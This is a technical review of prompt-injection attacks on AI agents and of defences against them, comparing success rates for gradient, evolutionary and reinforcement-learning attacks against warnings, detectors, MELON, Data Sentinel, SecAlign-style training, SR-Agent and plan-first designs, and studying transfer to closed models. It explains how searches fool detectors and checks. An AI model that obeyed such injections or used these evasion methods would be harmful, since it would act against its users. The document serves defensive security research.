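| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer responses that ignore injections | 96% |

### Warnings and delimiters in the prompt

The simplest defences change only the wording around the data. An application can warn the model to ignore any instructions on the ferry page, put delimiters around the page, or repeat the user's request after it.

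Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques*, compared such defences on 2,000 questions that a model had to answer from retrieved text. This table shows how often one fixed, hand-written attack, which combines several known tricks, succeeded:

| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 100% |
| Delimiters around the data | 78% | 100% |
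| Warning about instructions in the data | 63% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 57% | 100% |
| User's request repeated after the data | 21% | 35% |
| Chen and colleagues' best method | 0.05% | 0.05% |

On Qwen2-7B, the warning did not reduce the attacks' success. A plain injected request succeeded slightly more often with the warning (96%) than without it (92%). The two defences that worked best both put the user's request after the data. Chen and colleagues' method also inserts a made-up exchange before that request, in which the assistant reports an attack and the user confirms the real request.

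But the attacker in this table didn't adapt to any of the defences. Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, also did well in Nasr and colleagues' static tests, where attack success rates against it and Spotlighting were as low as 1%. Their evolutionary search then raised both rates above 95%. In the red-teaming competition, human participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

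Liu and colleagues found the same effect, but smaller, with Universal's gradient search. The defences they tested were delimiters, a warning, a repeated request, paraphrasing the data and splitting its tokens into smaller ones. Strings optimised without any defence were 32% less successful against these defences. When the researchers ran the search again with the defences in place, success recovered to 85% of its original level. If both figures are relative to the original 81%, the success rate fell to about 55% and then rose to about 69%. The test covered only the static objective on Llama-2-7B-chat.

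The three defences that rely on the model to recognise an injection failed consistently, even against the original strings. Nothing guarantees that the model will prioritise a warning over the injection, and an attacker can include the warning in the search to optimise the string for text that contains it.

### Detecting suspicious text

Liu and colleagues name one kind of defence as a weakness of their method, which is to measure how improbable a text looks to a language model. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens, it is

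PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity, while a string of unrelated word fragments from a gradient search has a very high one.

However, averaging perplexity over a long page can hide a short string. If 2,850 tokens of ordinary text have a perplexity of 20 and a planted string of 150 tokens has a perplexity of 5,000, the perplexity of the whole page is only about 26. A detector therefore has to score short stretches separately. Liu and colleagues also object to the compute that perplexity detection requires, which is at least one extra pass through a language model.

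A more basic limitation is that an injection doesn't have to look strange. RL-Hammer writes ordinary sentences, which would probably pass a perplexity check. AutoInject adds its suffix to a readable template, but *Learning to Inject* reports that some suffixes that worked on many cases were nonsense.

Three other detectors, Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small language models fine-tuned as classifiers on examples of injections and harmless text. Nasr and colleagues' search used each detector's verdict and confidence score as feedback. Many of the injections it found were neither obviously harmful nor openly meant to override the user, so a classifier reading them out of context had little basis for flagging them. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

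Making a detector stricter would catch more of these texts but also block more harmless ones, and Nasr and colleagues found that detectors already had more false alarms than the other defences. Even a low false alarm rate is a problem when injections are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million pages contain an injection, and a detector catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag about 10,000 harmless pages, so about one flagged page in a hundred will contain an attack.

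The success rate against a detector also depends heavily on the attacker's resources. AutoDojo's much shorter search succeeded far less often against PIGuard than the search that reached 71%. A detector may therefore be worth having against casual attackers, and Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as one part of a broader defence.

Data Sentinel and MELON are designed to keep part of the test secret from the attacker. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the data. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the data has presumably distracted it, and the application rejects the data. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack got past this check every time and still made the target model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have without the defence.

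MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent repeats a tool call from the first run, the instruction for that call probably came from the returned data. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check and 95% of the time when given the full design.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

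StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign change the model itself. StruQ puts the user's instruction and the data in separate parts of the input, then fine-tunes the model to follow only the instruction. SecAlign trains on pairs of responses instead, using a method called Direct Preference Optimization. Let x be a prompt containing the ferry page and its injection, y₊ a proper summary, and y₋ the response "marigold". The loss for this pair is

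L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds to each preference. The loss falls as the summary becomes more probable, and "marigold" less probable, than it was before training.

Meta-SecAlign adds a separate role for untrusted input to the chat format. It also places the training injections at random positions and uses the model's own responses as examples, which should help the model to generalise. But the training directly lowers the probability of "marigold" only for the injections in its dataset. This effect may carry over to other strings, but an optimised attack searches for strings where it doesn't.

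### How vulnerable is Meta-SecAlign-70B?

The developers of Meta-SecAlign reported a success rate of 2% for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo. Later studies of its 70-billion-weight version give very different numbers:

| Attack | Study | Attacker's goal | Cases | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six templates | *Learning to Inject* | Correct tool calls, hardest tasks | 32 | 0–3% | At most 16% |
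| AutoInject | *Learning to Inject* | Correct tool calls, hardest tasks | 32 | 21.88% | 11–39% |
| Evolutionary search | Nasr and colleagues | Correct tool calls | 80 | 96% | 90–99% |
| Best earlier gradient method, tuned | *Claudini* | One fixed word | 50 | 82% | 69–90% |
| AI-designed gradient method | *Claudini* | One fixed word | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |

The intervals are Wilson, like those for the small models. AutoInject succeeded in 7 of 32 cases, so its true success rate on tasks like these could plausibly be from 11% to 39%. Even 50 successes in 50 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 93%.

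The 21.88% and the 100% measure different things. In the *Claudini* test, the model received a harmless everyday instruction from the user and a planted text that included 20 optimised tokens. The attack succeeded if the model printed a particular word instead of following the user's instruction. The attacker had the weights and could compute gradients. AutoInject had neither, and its attack succeeded only if the agent chose the right tool and filled in every argument correctly.

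*Learning to Inject* also chose hard tasks. AgentDojo numbers its tasks roughly by difficulty, and the researchers took the two highest-numbered user tasks and the four highest-numbered attacker goals in each environment. Without an attack, Meta-SecAlign-70B completed only 3 of the 8 user tasks. Some attacks may therefore have failed because the agent accepted the injected instruction but couldn't carry it out.

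The gap between AutoInject and the evolutionary search is more surprising, because both methods attacked AgentDojo agents without using the weights. The search's larger query budget can't explain most of the gap, since half of its successes took 37 queries or fewer. The harder tasks must explain some of it, and the search probably also benefited from its stronger mutator and its access to the target's responses.

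*Claudini* also reports optimised attacks on two sizes of Meta-SecAlign. The best method designed by Claude succeeded 84% of the time on the 8-billion-weight version and 100% of the time on the larger one. The search on the larger model had ten times the compute, but each pass through that model uses about nine times as much, so the two searches could make roughly the same number of passes. The larger model was therefore no harder to attack, at least when the goal was a single word.

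Together, these results suggest that Meta-SecAlign-70B resists known templates well but searches poorly. AutoInject's 21.88% is best read as a lower limit for one attacker on difficult tasks. Results from a weaker attack can't show that the model would resist a stronger one. Nasr and colleagues likewise argue that evaluations in general can break a defence but can't prove that it is secure.

### Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning

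Some newer training defences do better against learned attackers. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train an agent on its own mistakes. They take records of agents completing tasks correctly and insert injections into some of the tool outputs. At each step, they sample three actions from the agent they are training, some of which follow the injection. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then writes a short explanation that restates the user's goal, identifies any injection, and compares the correct action with the agent's bad ones.

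The agent learns to produce this explanation and then the correct action. If H is everything the agent has read and done so far, C is the explanation and a is the correct action, the loss is

L = −log P(C | H) − log P(a | H, C)

The training data contains 3,698 task records but only 38 malicious goals, which the researchers reused across tasks and combined with 750 opening phrases. They call the resulting models SR-Agent.

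Wang and colleagues tested these models with a fixed AgentDojo template and with RL-Hammer, training a new attacker against each target. RL-Hammer's scores come from 100 InjecAgent cases and are averages over two training runs.

| Model | User tasks completed without an attack | AgentDojo template | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 7.59% | 98.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 23.7% | 0.95% | 69.5% |
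| SR-Agent, from Llama-3.1-8B | 37.1% | 1.26% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.8% | 16.97% | 59.5% |
| SR-Agent, from Qwen3-8B | 51.6% | 1.05% | 17.0% |

The two defended Llama models performed similarly against the template, which succeeded in 9 of 949 cases against Meta-SecAlign and 12 against SR-Agent. Against RL-Hammer, though, Meta-SecAlign was about four times as vulnerable as SR-Agent.

The 17.5% may still be too optimistic. Wen and colleagues reached 98% against Meta-SecAlign-8B on InjecAgent, well above the 69.5% that Wang and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 passes through the data, half as many as in the original settings, and the success rate against Meta-SecAlign was highest on the last pass. More training might also have raised the success rate against SR-Agent, but this is less certain because the rate for the Llama version peaked at 26.5% after 13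 passes and then fell. PISmith, which beat RL-Hammer on Meta-SecAlign, would be a useful further test.

The Llama version of SR-Agent completed more ordinary user tasks than the original model, but the Qwen version completed fewer.

The explanations seem to be essential for resisting a trained attacker. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same attacked tasks and correct actions but left the explanations out, RL-Hammer succeeded 60% of the time, about the same as with no defence. It succeeded 65% of the time when the explanations restated the goal and identified the injection but left out the comparison with the agent's own bad actions.

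When they switched off the trained Qwen model's reasoning, the template's success rate on AgentDojo rose from 1.05% to 14.33%. This tests the effect of reasoning more directly than comparing different models does, but only in a model trained to use its reasoning to look for injections. When the researchers merely asked the original Qwen3-8B to reason in the same way, the success rate fell only from 16.97% to 14.75%.

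### Training against an attacker that keeps improving

SR-Agent's training injections are fixed in advance. Another approach is to search for new attacks throughout training:

minimise over θ: E[ max over S: L(θ, S) ]

The inner part finds the string S that does the most damage to the current model, and the outer part changes the model's weights θ to reduce that damage. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, where researchers have studied such attacks for much longer, only this kind of training has produced meaningful robustness, and it protected models only against the types of attack used in training.

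OpenAI's GPT-Red programme does this on a large scale for language models, with attacker and defender models improving together. In effect, the company uses reinforcement-learning attacks to produce training material for its own models. Defenders are also rewarded for completing the user's task, which is important because a model could resist every injection by ignoring everything it read, but it would then be useless.

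In practice, how closely training approximates the inner maximum depends on how well the attacker searches for it. If GPT-Red's attacker never discovers some style of injection, the defenders aren't trained against it. A trained attacker can still make progress against a hardened model, as one did in OpenAI's *IH-Challenge*. Developers can retrain a model after finding such attacks, but outsiders can then search for new attacks on the retrained model.

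### Fixing the plan before reading the data

All the defences discussed so far let the model decide what to do after it has read the attacker's text. *Learning to Inject* describes CaMeL, a design from 2025, and the similar IPIGuard as, by contrast, separating planning from execution, so that the agent commits to a sequence of actions before it sees any untrusted data.

An ordinary agent chooses each action after reading the user's instruction I and all the data so far, including the planted string S. Its next action can be written as

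aₜ = LM(I ⊕ D ⊕ S)

An agent that plans first chooses the whole sequence from the instruction alone:

(a₁, …, aₖ) = LM(I)

S doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no string on the page can change which actions the agent takes or their order. If the user asks for an emailed summary of the ferry page, the plan is to open the page, summarise it and send the email. The plan contains no calendar call, so an injection can't make the agent add "marigold" to the calendar. This holds however much computing power the attacker has, provided the software enforces the plan.

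The guarantee covers the actions but not all the data passed through them. The page can still give a false departure time, and the emailed summary may repeat it. An injection might also put "marigold" into the summary. A planned action can be harmful too if the attacker supplies its details, such as a payment to an account number found on a web page. CaMeL therefore also checks where the values in each tool call came from, which lets it block some calls that were part of the plan.

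None of AutoDojo's attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded against CaMeL in 389 cases (Wilson interval 0% to about 1%). Confidence in CaMeL comes from its design, so the test is useful mainly as a check on the software, and a different attack might have exposed a mistake in the implementation.

Such designs make agents less flexible. *Learning to Inject* argues that they give up much of what makes agents useful, and its attacks target agents that can still change their plans in response to what they read. For example, a user might ask an agent to read the ferry company's email and do whatever is needed to rebook a cancelled trip. The agent can't know in advance whether that means filling in a form, writing a reply or paying a fee. AutoDojo's injections against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini also succeeded most often when the user's request left the details to a document. A fixed plan is therefore hardest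 to use on some of the tasks that most need protection.

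## What does access to the weights give an attacker, and do the results carry over to closed models?

Access to a model's weights lets an attacker compute gradients and test as many strings as they like in private. Strong attacks are possible without the weights, because reinforcement learning and evolutionary search can work from the model's outputs alone. Text optimised on an open-weight model often works on other models in the same family. In the most direct test, such text nearly always failed on closed models from other companies, although some other kinds of attack have carried over better.

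### Three levels of access

Nasr and colleagues distinguish white-box access from two levels of black-box access. At the higher black-box level, the attacker sends inputs and gets back a probability for every possible next token. At the lower level, the attacker gets only the finished text.

| Access to the target | Methods for which this is enough |
|---|---|
| Weights | GCG, Universal, Neural Exec |
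| Outputs with token probabilities | GCG with random replacements instead of gradients |
| Outputs only | AutoInject, RL-Hammer, PISmith, TAP, AutoDojo, the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues |

The middle level requires more than it may seem to, because the search needs the probability of "marigold" even when the model is about to describe the ferry service. An API that reports probabilities only for the few most likely tokens might leave out "mar".

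Attackers at the lowest level also differ in what they see. TAP's attacker model receives the agent's full reply and tool calls. AutoInject uses only whether the agent carried out the injected action, and AutoDojo needs only a count of successes. Someone who plants text on the ferry page and never learns what happened has to find the text by attacking some other system first.

Reinforcement learning requires the attacker model's weights, so AutoInject trains Qwen2.5-1.5B and RL-Hammer trains Llama-3.1-8B, both open-weight models. Open weights can therefore help someone attack a closed model even if they never run a search against an open-weight target.

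TAP does not train its attacker model, so the attacker can be a closed model, though such a model may refuse to write attacks. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the attacker, 37% of the final injections were empty because of refusals. Other outputs had the right format but contained warnings to the target that they were malicious. Changes to the set-up cut empty injections to 2%, but explicit refusals rose from 10% to 21%.

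Fine-tuning services may give an attacker partial access to a closed model. Some companies let customers train a closed model on their own examples, and may report the loss on those examples. The loss depends on the probability of the response the customer supplied, so in principle it could reveal some of the same information as token probabilities without exposing the weights. It would be a less reliable signal than token probabilities because the training also changes the model.

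### What open weights add when gradients aren't needed

The most obvious benefit of having the weights is unlimited private trials, with no company to notice the hostile queries and ban the account. Wen and colleagues suggest that future methods could also use local models to decide which queries are worth sending to a closed model.

A downloaded model also stays the same, whereas a company can replace a closed model at any time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The researchers later reran 2,679 successful injections from the competition, which worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the gap exists because some of the injections were originally used against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the comparison suggests that a model update can stop many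 of an attacker's existing injections from working.

Open-weight models also come with their tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. This matters because a gradient search works on tokens, but the attacker publishes text. If the search produces the tokens "mar" and "ig", but the target's tokeniser turns the resulting text into the single token "marig", the model receives a sequence that the search never tested. Hofer and colleagues reject any replacement whose text doesn't convert back into the same tokens, a check that requires the target's tokeniser.

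The chat format is public too, so an attacker can imitate its tags. Including these tags makes a trigger more specialised, so Pasquini and colleagues left them out of a hand-written trigger that they wanted to work across models.

Token probabilities can also give a finer score than a yes or no. Their practical value against agents is less certain. They didn't help Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search, but Hofer and colleagues' version of GCG with random replacements still relied on them.

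### Knowing the model without knowing the application

An attacker may have a model's weights and still not know the application's instructions, the user's request, the available tools or the filters. Neural Exec assumes this kind of attacker. An employee of a company that uses a closed model may instead know the application well but have no access to the weights.

Hofer and colleagues varied both kinds of knowledge. In the single-task version of each attack, the attacker knew the user's task and the contents of the agent's environment. In the universal version, the attacker optimised one trigger over 18 sample cases from three of AgentDojo's four environments. These are the success rates on Qwen3-4B for the same 80 test cases:

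| Attack | Exact task known | Sample tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, using the weights | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| TAP, using outputs only | 44.6% | 45.2% |

Neither kind of knowledge raised the success rate in this test. TAP had GPT-5 writing its injections and GCG had no such help, so TAP's lead doesn't mean that having less access is an advantage. Knowing the exact task did matter when the weaker GPT-5-mini was the attacker model. TAP's success rate then fell to 36.6% for known tasks and 10.7% for sample tasks. The 36.6% figure is the TAP score in the comparison with AutoInject, so TAP with GPT-5 would have slightly beaten AutoInject's 42.5%.

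Hofer and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why the stronger attacker model could do without it. The agent's input already contains the names of its tools and the format for calling them, so an injection can state a goal in ordinary words and leave the agent to write the call.

The 18 samples included some of the test cases but none of the travel cases. On Qwen3-4B, universal TAP was only slightly less effective on the travel cases, while universal GCG's effectiveness fell more. On GPT-5, universal TAP worked on new combinations of tasks within the three familiar environments but never on the travel cases. An attacker may therefore not need the user's exact request, but may still need a reasonable idea of what the application is for.

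Knowledge of the filters can matter as well, as it did in Nasr and colleagues' attack on the defence MELON.

### From open-weight models to closed ones

In 2024, Pasquini and colleagues found an early sign that lessons from open-weight models could carry over to closed ones. On the February 2024 version of GPT-4, a trigger they wrote by hand, using patterns from their optimised triggers, succeeded about five times as often as older hand-written triggers. The older ones therefore can't have worked much more than 20% of the time. This doesn't show that the optimised triggers themselves would have worked on GPT-4. Pasquini and colleagues also report that optimised triggers transferred better between models when the search started from a hand-written sentence rather than random tokens.

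Hofer and colleagues tested the strings directly. They took GCG strings optimised on Qwen3-4B and ran them unchanged on seven other models:

| Target | Strings for one task | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

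The source rates are higher than GCG's usual 23% or 24% because the researchers kept only 20 pairs of tasks on which the strings had worked at least sometimes. This selection probably exaggerates the drop on other models, since some strings will have worked on the source by luck. But luck can't explain why the same strings kept working on much larger Qwen models and almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude.

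Within the family, universal strings transferred better than strings made for one task, keeping about 76% of their source model success rate on Qwen3-32B compared with 40%. A string that has to work in many contexts may depend less on the details of one model's response. The plain instruction between the optimised tokens must also account for some of the success, since it sometimes worked by itself on Qwen3-4B.

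This experiment used only one source model. Hofer and colleagues point out that optimising on several models together might transfer better.

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* also tests transfer from open-weight models, but with a trained attacker model. Training against Llama-3.1-8B alone carried over poorly to closed models, but adding the hardened Meta-SecAlign-8B as a second training target made more difference:

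| Closed target | Trained on the two open-weight models | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% |

RL-Hammer doesn't use gradients from its targets, so open weights gave these attackers a free and private way to practise. The resulting attacks worked on two of the older closed models but hardly at all on GPT-5. The best transferred GCG attack succeeded 3% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 1% on GPT-4o, about as often as a plain request.

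*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) studies a related attack, in which optimised text makes a model place an item higher in a list. It optimises the text on Llama-3.1-8B, then tests it on other models. On three other open-weight models, the item's average rank changed by no more than 0.55 places. On GPT-5.1 it worsened from 3.37 to 5.76, where 1 is the top of the list. The paper claims only a partial effect and calls reliable attacks on closed models an open problem.

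*SEAL* (October 2026) reports better transfer for text planted in an agent's tools. Triggers based on structural patterns, optimised on either a Qwen or a Llama model, remained effective on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. What the paper calls contradiction-triggered attacks transferred less well. The results may differ from Hofer and colleagues' because an agent has more reason to follow a tool's description than a passage on a web page, or because the search methods differ. Until someone runs both searches on the same tasks, the near-zero rates for GCG strings don't establish a general limit on transfer from open-weight models.

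### Why attacks on robust models travel further

The competition's reruns suggest that how well an attack transfers depends heavily on which model it originally broke. The 44 injections that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Injections that had broken the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

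People wrote these injections, and competitors could adapt one that worked on one model to another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. Still, *SEAL*'s optimised triggers show a similar pattern. Triggers made on Qwen worked well on Llama models, while those made on Llama, generally the more vulnerable family in *SEAL*'s tests, did worse on Qwen.

Hofer and colleagues' reading of successful TAP injections suggests a reason. On Qwen3-4B, text that posed as an order from an authority often worked at the first attempt. GPT-5 tended to ignore such orders, and often asked for more details instead of acting. The few injections that worked on it looked like ordinary document content or presented the attacker's action as a step towards what the user wanted. A search against a vulnerable model can stop once a crude command works, so the injections it finds may be useless against a model that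 ignores such commands.

RL-Hammer's results only partly fit this explanation. Training on a hardened model helped against GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But an attacker trained on GPT-5 succeeded 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while one trained on the weaker GPT-4o reached 56%. The style of injection that a training run happens to find may matter as much as the robustness of the model it trains on.

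### AutoInject's transfer between closed models

*Learning to Inject* trained both AutoInject and RL-Hammer on GPT-5-nano and tried the resulting attacks on other models. This tests a realistic plan, in which an attacker searches for attacks on a cheap model and uses them against a different one. Because GPT-5-nano is closed, the experiment doesn't test whether open weights help.

One test paired the same attacker goal with each of the 16 user tasks in AgentDojo's banking environment. The other used eight pairs of user task and attacker goal from all four AgentDojo environments.

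| Target | AutoInject, fixed goal | RL-Hammer, fixed goal | AutoInject, eight pairs | RL-Hammer, eight pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 22.9% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 4.2% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 0.0% | 55.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano (source) | – | – | 10.0% | 25.0% |

The two AutoInject results on Gemini 2.5 Flash show how much a transfer rate can depend on the test cases. The strings almost never worked with one fixed goal but worked more than half the time on the mixed pairs. This model may resist the fixed goal or handle it badly.

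In the runs behind the 55.8% figure, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the user's task only 6.7% of the time, down from 50% without an attack, which means many users would have noticed that something was wrong. In the fixed-goal test, where the injection nearly always failed, the model completed 34.6% of user tasks.

Eight pairs are also too few to support a general claim. If each of AutoInject's five strings ran three times on each pair, 55.8% would be 67 successes in 120 runs, but one easy pair could account for 15 of them. The paper's text reports a statistically significant lead over RL-Hammer on four of the five targets, but its table marks only three as significant. On the fifth target, GPT-5-nano, RL-Hammer did better, though it succeeded only on the two banking pairs, which resembled its training tasks.

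Some of the attacks that transferred weren't specific to the task or the model. One recurring nonsense pattern worked for up to 70 pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the paper traces it to the examples in the attacker model's prompt.

Querying the target directly still works far better than transferring a string from another model. On GPT-4.1-nano's banking cases, AutoInject's success rate was 97.69% with direct queries and 7.9% with strings transferred from GPT-5-nano. The direct attack had many attempts at each case and the transfer test used a single goal, but the gap is very large.

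### Is a well-informed attacker realistic?

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the defence's design, an assumption that goes back to a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. Nasr and colleagues adopt it because they want to know whether an attacker can break a defence at all, not how much effort it takes. They accept that some systems are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone could perform, but a defence that fails after a day on a GPU cluster isn't one of them.

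*Learning to Inject* argues that an attacker who plants text rarely sees the agent's full output, and that RL-Hammer's access to the target environment is unrealistic. But AutoInject's main results depend on a similar advantage, because the attacker can run the same agent on the same user task up to 260 times. A real user won't open a web page 260 times while the attacker adjusts its text, so the attacker would need their own copy of the application, or something close to it. The paper's transfer tests are an attempt to address this problem.

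On the other hand, an attacker on the open web doesn't need a high success rate. If a transferred string works on 1% of visits and the visits are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 visits is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Real visits aren't independent, because a string may work for one kind of request and never for another. But the competition also suggests that attackers gain by continuing to try. Successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off, even on Claude Opus 4.5, where only 0.5% of attempts succeeded.

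How strong an attacker to assume depends on the claim. A developer who says that a defence stops prompt injection should test it against someone who knows the design and can search for as long as they like, because designs leak and one attacker can publish a string for everyone else to use. An estimate of how often a particular closed product will suffer an attack next month should assume a weaker attacker, with few queries and little feedback. If an application runs a public open-weight model, attackers do know the model and can search against it for as long as they like. This was true of HuggingChat, the service on which Pasquini and colleagues tried their attack. Its operator could keep the prompts, tools and filters private and limit what the agent could do after reading a page, but anyone could download the model and practise on it.
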